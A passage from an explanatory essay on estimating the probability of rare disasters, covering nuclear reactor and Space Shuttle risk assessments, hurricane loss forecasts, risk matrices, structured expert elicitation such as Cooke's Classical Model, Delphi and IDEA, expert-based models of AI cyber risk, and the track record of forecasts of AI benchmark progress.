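| American commercial reactors | 1 | about 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Commercial accidents worldwide to 2012 | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 |
| The same, with Fukushima's three reactors counted separately | 5 | 15,080 | 1 in 3,000 |
| A wider count that includes experimental reactors | 10 | about 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |

The second row comes from Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett's *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, and the last from Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*. It makes sense to count Fukushima as one accident when estimating how often accidents happen, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, but as three when comparing the record with a risk per reactor. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power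 Reactors*, an industry account, also counts three significant accidents, but over more than 20,000 reactor-years, so its rate is lower, at less than 1 in 6,600.

The study's estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years was probably too low, but not absurdly so. It covered only American reactors cooled by ordinary water, and for those it implied a 22% chance of at least one meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years. The worldwide record fits the estimate less well. If the estimate were right, there would be only a 4% chance of three or more accidents in 15,080 reactor-years. But that record includes Chernobyl, a Soviet design the study did not cover. Three accidents in that time is a rate of about 1 in 5,000, which is within the study's margin of error of up to 1 in 4,000, though the rate from the widest count of accidents is well outside it.

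Some defenders of the Reactor Safety Study thought it had overstated the risk. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, the consultants Science Applications, Inc. replied to the reviewers that the study's estimate of meltdown risk was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. If the risk was 12 times lower, the American plants had only about a 2% chance of a meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years. But the consultants also thought the study's margins of error were too narrow by a factor of 13.

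Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the true risk in the 1970s was four to ten times the study's figure. The tenfold estimate comes from the two accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years, and choosing a period because it contains two accidents tends to exaggerate the rate. They also argue that only Fukushima came from a kind of failure the study had fully analysed. Leaving out the other two accidents gives a rate of 1 in 15,000, close to the study's estimate. Those omitted kinds of failure may explain the study's error, but the error still matters because people living near a reactor need to know the risk from every cause.

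Today's risk may be lower than any of these averages, because plants have changed after each accident. The world's reactors now add about 450 reactor-years annually, so a rate of one meltdown per 1,900 reactor-years would mean a meltdown about every four years. There have been no meltdowns in the roughly 7,000 reactor-years since Fukushima. The chance of going that long without one is about 2.5% if the rate is 1 in 1,900 and 25% if it is 1 in 5,000.

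### What NASA thought of the Space Shuttle

NASA was confident enough in the Shuttle to put a schoolteacher on board *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986. Afterward, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a Shuttle was to be lost on any one flight. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers said roughly 1 in 100 and managers said 1 in 100,000. He noted that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

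Others also made estimates, which Benjamin and colleagues collected:

| Date | Source of the estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Consultants' engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Consultants' use of failure records | about 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA's first risk assessment, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | A similar NASA assessment, unpublished | 1 in 234 |
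| 2003–2010 | NASA's full risk assessments | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more was about one in a million under the managers' risk estimate and 39% under the engineers' estimate.

The 1983 estimate was based on the failure record of earlier rockets. An Air Force safety officer had made a similar count and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle used two solid-fuel boosters, and 1 booster in 270 failed. The earlier record therefore overstated the boosters' risk, at least after NASA redesigned them, but it was much closer than the estimate of 1 in 100,000.

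NASA had some of this evidence before *Challenger* flew and chose not to use it. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* describes a study for a planned Shuttle flight that would carry plutonium. The study found that about 1 booster in 40 had failed, but NASA decided to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. Feynman quoted an argument from a NASA document that the Shuttle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people. The managers' number seems to have reflected how safe the Shuttle needed to be more than how safe they expected it to be.

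Jones traces this attitude to the Apollo programme, when an assessment put the chance of success below 5%. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers would do "irreparable harm", and stopped the assessment work. Astronauts then landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts, and everyone on those flights came home, so the assessment now looks far too pessimistic. Jones thinks the early fear of failure made the engineers unusually careful. If so, the assessment may have helped prevent the failures it predicted. Apollo's success led NASA to distrust the method just before it designed a much riskier spacecraft.

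NASA later estimated what the risk had been on each early flight. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, repeats a newspaper's summary of the results: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, and 1 in 90 by the end. (Benjamin and colleagues give 1 in 12 for the first flight.) Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had fixed its main causes. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, more debris hit the Shuttle and the estimated risk rose by about 80%; a piece of foam destroyed *Columbia* in 2003.

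These figures may be too high. If they are right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before the *Challenger* disaster without losing a Shuttle. The analysts also knew what had destroyed both Shuttles, which makes it easy to overestimate the probability of those causes. But even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was probably too optimistic for the early flights.

Other new rockets have had the same trouble. Benjamin and colleagues studied 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. About 28% of the systems' first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all their launches. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that risk assessments usually describe a mature rocket, after testing and early failures have exposed the worst faults. The first crew on a new rocket faces a higher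 risk than those assessments estimate.

### Hurricanes that didn't come

Formal analysis can also exaggerate risk. Insurers had long estimated hurricane losses from about a century of storm records. After the destructive seasons of 2004 and 2005, the modelling firm Risk Management Solutions (RMS) decided that history was no longer a good guide. It met a group of hurricane scientists in October 2005 and used their judgements to forecast the next five years. In March 2006, RMS raised its estimate of annual losses in Florida and along the Gulf Coast by 40%, Insurance Journal reported in *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* (2006).

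A newspaper investigation quoted in *82 billion prediction* (Pielke, 2010) found that the change opened an $82 billion gap between the money insurers had and the money they now seemed to need. Insurers spent years trying to close the gap by raising prices and cancelling policies.

PropertyCasualty360 (2008) compared the RMS forecast with the first three seasons. Insured losses were $13.3 billion, while the RMS model implied $42 billion and the long-term average implied $30 billion. No hurricane struck the American mainland in 2009 or 2010. A study of the full five years, reported by the insurance news site Artemis, found that RMS and two rival firms with similar forecasts had severely overestimated losses.

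RMS objected early on that two quiet years could not test its forecast, and Pielke (2007) published the firm's reply in *RMS Response to Forecast Evaluation*. The objection was fair, because one great storm can cost more than a decade of small ones, and the long-term average had also been much too high. The number of storms is a steadier test. About 1.7 hurricanes a year strike the United States on average. Over five years, the historical average implied eight or nine hurricanes and a 40% increase would have meant about 12, but only four struck. That count favours the historical average over the forecast by roughly seven or eight to one, which is fairly strong evidence but not proof.

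The way RMS obtained the forecast is another reason to doubt it. RMS asked for scientists' views just after two record seasons, when a lasting change must have seemed most plausible. Pielke, who studies disaster losses and took part in a later round in 2008, thought the procedure was biased and its result predetermined. The scientists were choosing among statistical models that RMS had given them, though RMS called the forecast a scientific consensus.

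### Risk matrices and the wrong pandemic

Many governments and companies use a risk matrix instead of calculating probabilities. They draw a grid with likelihood on one side and damage on the other, and colour each square green, yellow or red. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of risks.

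A risk matrix can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. Suppose a matrix splits likelihood into "low" and "high" at 50%, and damage at £50 million. A 40% chance of losing £35 million is low on both scales, so the matrix rates it "low". A 60% chance of losing £15 million is high only on likelihood, so it gets "medium". But the first risk has the higher expected cost, £14 million compared with £9 million.

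Cox showed that this can happen to a whole list of risks. In one example, each risk's chance in percent and cost in millions add up to 75, and every risk rated "medium" has a lower expected cost than every risk rated "low". Following the ratings would then be worse than choosing at random. The problem arises when more likely events do less damage, which is usually true of disasters.

Britain's National Risk Register used a matrix of this kind. Its 2017 edition put pandemic flu in the highest class for damage, since it could make half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. It listed new infectious diseases separately, with an outbreak that might make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. COVID-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

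The flu entry was a good forecast of a pandemic's size, since the death toll from COVID-19 fell inside its range. The entry for new diseases was too low by a factor of more than 2,000, because it assumed that doctors would contain any outbreak. The government had prepared for a flu pandemic and largely ignored the possibility of another disease as infectious as flu.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in July 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had relied too heavily on a single flu scenario and had planned more for dealing with the effects of a disease than for stopping its spread. Britain had no system ready for mass testing and contact tracing. South Korea did much better at both in early 2020, after an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, had caught it unprepared in 2015. The inquiry recommended that officials assess a range of scenarios for each type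 of risk.

The inquiry had the benefit of hindsight, and flu was a sensible thing to fear after four flu pandemics in a hundred years. But adding a second scenario did not take unusual foresight, since SARS had already spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003 and British officials had rehearsed a MERS outbreak in 2016.

### Finding the weak points

Engineers who defend probabilistic risk assessment often say that the final number matters less than what they learn by calculating it. Lewis and colleagues largely agreed. They advised the NRC to use the method much more to decide which dangers to work on first, and not to rely on absolute probabilities without good data.

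There is good evidence for this defence. The 1975 study found that a problem with one type of valve contributed most to the risk of a core melt in one kind of reactor, and the industry had dealt with it by 1978. The study also listed small leaks and human error among the main dangers, when regulators were more worried about large pipe breaks. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had not changed its priorities to match. Six months later, a small leak and confused operators wrecked the reactor at Three Mile Island. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history on the regulator's blog, credits that accident with rescuing the method. The early Shuttle study also correctly identified the boosters as the greatest risk.

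A ranking of risks can also be right when the total is badly wrong. If every estimate on a list is four times too low, the order stays the same. But the errors are rarely uniform. The 1975 study did not treat fire as an important cause of accidents, although the fire at Browns Ferry was the most serious accident at an American commercial reactor until then.

The Shuttle is a worse case. Benjamin and colleagues estimated what a good analysis of the first flight would have found without knowledge of the two later accidents. They got a total risk of about 1 in 42, and booster failure and debris, which caused those accidents, made up only about 7% of it. An engineer who used these estimates to set priorities would have spent most of the effort on other risks. In an estimate that used knowledge of both accidents, those two causes accounted for most of the risk.

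Ranking the ways a reactor can fail helps an engineer make it safer, but a government deciding whether to build one still needs an estimate of how likely it is to fail. An astronaut deciding whether to fly needs the same estimate for the spacecraft.

### Where the numbers can be trusted

Airlines make about 40 million flights a year and have a handful of fatal crashes. If analysts estimated the risk of a fatal crash at one in 50 million flights and it was really one in five million, they would find out within a year. Nuclear reactors accumulate only about 450 reactor-years of operation a year, so it would take more than 130 years without a meltdown to rule out a risk of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year with 95% confidence. The Shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years, and NASA kept changing the design.

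Near misses can speed up the checking, but the estimates that matter most for a catastrophe often have the least data. If 450 reactors all matched the event tree given at the start, together they would have four or five leaks a year, and a leak with one failed pump about every 22 years. Engineers could soon tell whether leaks were more common than they had assumed. They would learn much less about the flood, which would disable both pumps about once in 220 years.

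A long record is also useful only if the future resembles it. The century of storm records that insurers used before 2006 was a better guide than the scientists' five-year forecast, but it would become a worse one if the climate changed enough. It was reasonable for RMS to ask whether that had already happened, though nobody can be sure of the answer in advance.

Probabilistic risk assessment works best on machines that exist in large numbers, fail often enough to leave records and change slowly. It is weakest on new designs and dangers that depend on human decisions. There is no measured failure rate for a president's decisions in a nuclear crisis, or for most of the steps by which advanced AI might escape control. An analyst can still draw a tree of the events that could lead to such a disaster, and may find a weak point by doing so, but has to rely on experts' estimates for most of the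 numbers.

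## Structured ways of questioning and combining experts

When analysts have no failure records, their estimate depends on which experts they ask, how they ask and how they combine the answers. Pielke thought RMS had handled these choices badly in its hurricane forecast. Expert elicitation is the general name for set procedures that try to handle them better. The most thoroughly tested procedure, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988, gives experts a test and weights their opinions by their scores.

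### Cooke's Classical Model

In Cooke's Classical Model, experts answer seed questions as well as the questions the analyst cares about. Seed questions come from the experts' field, and the analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the true value should fall in these ranges, from lowest to highest, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

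Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out how the scoring works. Suppose there are *N* seed questions, *s*ₖ is the share of true answers that landed in bin *k*, and *p*ₖ is the share that should have. The analyst first calculates

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ),

which is zero for a perfect match. The calibration score is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large through bad luck. The analyst reads it off a standard statistical curve (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). A score near 0 means luck is a poor excuse.

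An expert could pass this test with ranges too wide to be of any use, so there is also an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers the true answer and every expert's numbers, and widens it by 10% at each end. If bin *k* takes up a share *r*ₖ of that range, the expert's information score for the question is

Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ),

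and the analyst averages this over all the seed questions.

Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get zero weight. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting combined forecast as if it came from one more expert, and keeps the value that gives the best score.

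Suppose two members of a panel, A and B, answer ten seed questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, each gives the same three numbers for every question, and other members' answers extend the range to 0–100.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Low, middle and high numbers | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True answers in each bin (ideal: 0.5, 4.5, 4.5, 0.5) | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 3, 2 |
| *T* | 1.5 | 10.6 |
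| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.155 | 0.016 |
| Weight, if only these two count | 91% | 9% |

B's ranges should have contained nine of the ten answers but contained five. B is five times as informative as A, but this doesn't make up for a calibration score nearly 50 times lower. With a cut-off above 0.014, B would get no weight.

A single question can change the result a lot. If one of the three answers that were below B's low number had been just above it, B's calibration score would have been 0.10 and B's weight 43%. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a related objection by Bolger and Rowe, that the weights are uncertain, a problem that equal weights avoid.

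### Whether the weights help

Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate. In 26 of those studies, however, the top-scoring expert passed the test of statistical accuracy at the usual 5% level.

Some of the failures may be unfair because the test treats seed questions as independent. If ten of them are about growth in neighbouring countries, a regional recession can make a well-calibrated expert wrong on all ten. When Calleo simulated seed questions with shared causes, the test failed up to 68% of well-calibrated experts instead of the intended 5%. In three real social-science studies, he estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

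Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested the weights on the seed questions because analysts rarely learn the answers to the target questions. They set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions, scored the combined forecast on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen less than once in a thousand if the two were equally good. But the typical advantage was modest, with a combined score 1.4 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.4 times when the same questions were used to set and test the weights.

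Performance weights did better because they gave narrower ranges. They had about twice the information score of equal weights but only three-quarters of the calibration score. Colson and Cooke consider that loss of calibration small, but someone who mainly wants to avoid bad surprises could reasonably prefer equal weights.

Cooke evaluated his own method, and independent tests have had mixed results. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, used the rest to set the weights, and checked the forecast for the omitted question. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a clear advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they expanded the set to 40.

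Cooke objects that testing by leaving out one question at a time is biased against his weights. In his example, one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If the tester removes one tail, the first expert looks four times as credible as the second, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. The tester then scores that forecast against the removed tail. Removing a head likewise lowers the combined chance of heads to 32%.

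Eggstaff and colleagues avoided this by testing every possible split in 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 45 of them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) repeats another complaint about Cooke's early tests, that he judged the weights with the same formula that sets them. Eggstaff and colleagues partly answered this complaint by also checking which middle estimate was closer to the truth, and the performance-weighted one was closer 74% of the time.

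Performance weighting did much worse in some studies than its average suggests. In a study labelled San Diego, performance weights looked better than equal weights on the full set of seed questions but did worse on held-out questions at every split size. At the 80% split, their combined score was less than half that of equal weights. Colson and Cooke found that the number of experts and the number of seed questions didn't predict where the method would work. It worked better when the best expert was well calibrated, which an analyst can't know before running the test.

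### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to improve experts' answers before anyone combines them. Each expert privately gives an estimate with reasons. A facilitator then sends round an anonymous summary, so the experts don't know which opinion came from the most senior person. They revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers settle. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that three rounds typically take three to four months.

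The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a shorter version with two changes. Experts talk to each other directly between their first and second estimates, and they aren't asked to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* explains that the discussion is for sharing evidence and clarifying ambiguous wording, while the estimates stay anonymous so that peer pressure doesn't distort them. The analyst then averages the second estimates. For quantities, experts give a lowest and highest plausible value and a best guess, then say how sure they are that the true value lies in that range, which is meant to reduce overconfidence.

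In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods.

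There is less evidence on IDEA, and some of it comes from people who helped develop the protocol. In *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, they report that it has helped groups predict which research findings will replicate. It also did well against prediction markets in early studies. These tests used questions that could be checked fairly soon, not forecasts of rare disasters.

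### Paying people to predict each other

Forecasters may not try hard if nobody will score their forecasts. Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, gives them a reason to. The organisers divide careful forecasters into groups and pay each group for predicting another group's typical answer. If members expect the other group to look hard for the truth, their best strategy is to do the same.

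Karger and colleagues tested this on questions with known outcomes. They randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, to an ordinary proper score based on what happened, or to no accuracy incentive. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) summarises their finding that reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate forecasts than no incentive and was only slightly and insignificantly worse than the proper score. People assigned to reciprocal scoring also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those assigned to the proper score. A second study used questions with no observable outcome, so it could show only that the procedure was workable.

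The method can't correct an error that everyone shares. If both groups put a risk at 1% when it is 5%, both get perfect marks. It can also penalize better-informed forecasters. A forecaster who has private evidence for 5% but expects the others to say 1% gets a higher score by saying 1%. These problems matter most for risks that nobody has experienced, where people tend to read the same few arguments.

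### Choosing seed questions for an unprecedented disaster

Seed questions work best when they closely resemble the target question. Scientists at the volcano observatory on Montserrat have used Cooke's model repeatedly, and they could ask about the same volcano and soon learn the answers. For a loss of control over AI, it isn't clear which questions would be similar enough. An analyst could ask when AI will pass certain tests, how much ransomware will cost next year or how often safety measures will fail. An expert might do well on one of these and badly on another, and nobody knows which result best indicates how well the expert judges the risk of extinction. The cross-validation by Colson and Cooke shows that skill carries over from some seed questions to others in the same study, but not that it carries over to the target question.

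The usual seed questions also don't test how well experts judge very small probabilities. Cooke's score depends only on which of four bins the truth falls into, and the outer bins lie below 5% and above 95%. Two experts could give identical numbers and get the same weight even if one believes there is a 1-in-100 chance of a death toll above a million and the other believes the chance is 1 in 100,000. Asking for a 0.1% number wouldn't help much, because it would take about a thousand seed questions to expect one answer beyond it.

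The choice of average also matters more for remote risks. If one expert says 10% and another says 1 in 100,000, their ordinary average is about 5%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is 0.1%, and the harmonic mean, which gives even more weight to the lower number, is about 1 in 50,000. For experts who say 40% and 60%, all three averages lie between 48% and 50%. The analyst's choice of average can therefore make a panel on a remote risk seem alarmist or complacent.

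### AI risk models built on experts' estimates

AI researchers have started to combine elicitation with the engineers' method of breaking an accident into steps. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which the research group SaferAI asked experts how much AI would help a criminal gang create and deploy malicious software against a large company. Earlier forecasters had put the gang's chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts saw five hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark, in order of difficulty. For each exercise, they estimated the gang's chance of success if that was the hardest one its AI could solve.

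Seven experts finished, and Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The experts worked in two groups, following the IDEA protocol, with 15 minutes for each exercise. The estimates were 30–35% for the AI of the time and 40–65% for AI that could solve the hardest exercises. Discussion made the members of each group agree more but widened the gap between the groups. On the fourth exercise, the first group's average rose from 52% to 58% after discussion, while the second group's stayed at about 33%. The first group thought such an AI would make up for a gang's lack of skill, but the second thought real attacks are much messier than exercises. An analyst with only one of these groups would have seen close agreement and might have trusted it.

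SaferAI's larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covers nine kinds of cyberattack. The team estimates the yearly damage from each by multiplying the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage per success. To estimate the chance of success, they divide the attack into steps and ask how likely each step is to work if the previous one has. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine agreed to take part, giving estimates in two rounds with a discussion in between. Modeling one kind of attack takes up to 50 estimates from each expert, so the nine worked only on ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other kinds, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts.

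The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some of this is inevitable, since a probability can't exceed 100% and the number of attackers has no such limit. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the starting figure without it. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors widened the gap, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold.

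The models implied that the best AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two. The falls may be partly an artefact of the way the team turned ranges into averages. For quantities, they used the formula

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the starting estimate for damage is most likely $1 million, with a range of zero to $20 million and a mean of $4 million. If a simulated expert's estimate for attacks with AI is also most likely $1 million, but with a range of $0.5 million to $1.5 million, the mean is $1 million. The risk seems to have fallen by three-quarters, although the best guess hasn't changed. Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts' ranges were too narrow in this way, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

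They also gave all nine human experts equal weight. The experts disagreed most about quantities, and seed questions about recent ransomware payments or arrests might have shown whose estimates to trust. A critic on the forum LessWrong guessed that asking experts directly for the total risk would be better than building a model. SaferAI replied in *Quantitative AI risk assessment a starting point*, conceding that relying on two benchmarks is probably the approach's main limitation. Breaking the risk into steps does at least show where people disagree, as it did with Bunn's estimate of nuclear terrorism.

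Other studies have asked experts for the final probability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three Delphi rounds in late 2025, asking them to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these risks, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continued. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. They surely aren't independent, and the paper's definition of catastrophe is broad, since it includes losses above $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. Cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars by some estimates. As with the dirty bomb in Lugar's survey, the total mixes harms of very different sizes.

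### What anyone has checked

None of these studies has compared an estimate of harm from AI with the harm that occurred. Lorenz and Fritz came closest to a large test of the method, though they used benchmark results rather than attacks. They asked panels of simulated experts to predict how well AI agents would do on three cybersecurity benchmarks, given the results of other agents. With the two leading models, the predictions were typically off by about five percentage points. Most of this skill disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, so the predictions relied on prior information about particular systems. The panels' ranges contained the true result only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

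*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports estimates by 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The median respondent thought AI wouldn't match such a team until after 2030, but the researchers then ran the test and found that AI already could.

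As a seed question, this counts against the panel's knowledge of AI. It doesn't show whether 1.5% is too high or too low, though anyone who stood by their answers should have moved towards that figure. The epidemic forecasts will be very hard to check, since even ten years without such an epidemic would favour 0.3% over 1.5% by only 1.13 to one.

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a small group of experts estimated the chance of a $10 billion attack in 2026 by a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself. Their estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI able to help with such an attack was widely available. The year's outcome can test the higher estimate only if that assumption held.

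*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this lack of checks. Many thought current models may give only a lower limit on risk, because they cover few of the many possible scenarios. Most models also treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. Modelling the links between inputs takes a lot of work, since even ten inputs form 45 pairs.

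The workshop's most practical suggestion was to test parts of a model. Researchers can randomly give some novice hackers access to an AI system, set everyone the same task, and compare the difference in success between the two groups with what the experts predicted. This can test the estimate for one step of an attack with today's AI, but not how many criminals will attempt the attack or how much a more capable system would help them.

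## How forecasts about AI have fared so far

It is too early to check most estimates of harm from AI, but many forecasts of what AI would be able to do can now be compared with results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Since 2021, most forecasters have underestimated how well AI systems would score.

### Benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted how AI systems would score on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best system then got about 7% right. The forecasters expected about 13% by the following June, but the best system got 50%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Progress was slower than they predicted only on the benchmark most relevant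 to safety, which tests whether image-recognition systems can correctly identify pictures altered to fool them.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters' predictions were again too low in Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023, and that AI experts' predictions were even lower. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, instead ranks the professional forecasters as the least accurate, and Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus as the most accurate.

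Steinhardt published his first results in July 2022, while the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on long-term risks was under way, but its participants made the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute later worked out what probability each group had given to four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
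| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Rapid progress in language models drove all four results, so they were closer to one big surprise than to four. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' forecasts and 1 in 500 on the experts'. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts, who gave it a little under four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

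Superforecasters earned their reputation in world politics, where expecting slow change usually works well. That habit probably made their AI forecasts less accurate. The experts did better on AI, but the two groups scored about the same across all 38 questions with known outcomes.

Forecasts that extend past trends can also be wrong. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles, language models' scores rose from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that many people therefore expected real progress to take years. But in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76%.

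### Forecasts made since 2025

Forecasters who answered in 2022 had never seen ChatGPT, which partly excuses their errors. Since June 2025, the institute has collected new forecasts about once a month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy groups, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its co-authors include Narayanan, who doubts that anyone can estimate the risk of extinction from AI.

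LEAP's experts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025, their median forecasts for the best score on a set of hard programming problems were 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three. The experts' forecast was still about five years too late, but the jump in ability was smaller than the percentages suggest.

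In spring 2026, LEAP asked for forecasts of a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of the longest software tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already most of the rise that experts had expected by the end of the year.

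The panel has raised its expectations slightly. In both summer 2025 and spring 2026, members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as the credit card, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of respondents changed their rating by no more than a point.

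After readers objected, the institute corrected one of LEAP's headline results. Murphy and colleagues had first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that "rapid" progress would best describe the world in 2030, and a 28% chance for "slow" progress. But the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose each description. Someone who was certain of rapid progress, but expected only 23% of the panel to choose that description, should have answered 23%. The institute reworded the finding as a forecast of the panel's opinion. The scored forecasts don't depend on that question.

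A group with more alarming views did better. Before 2025 or early in it, 421 people, mostly followers of a website called AI Digest, forecast how AI would develop that year. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like human extinction. These results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*:

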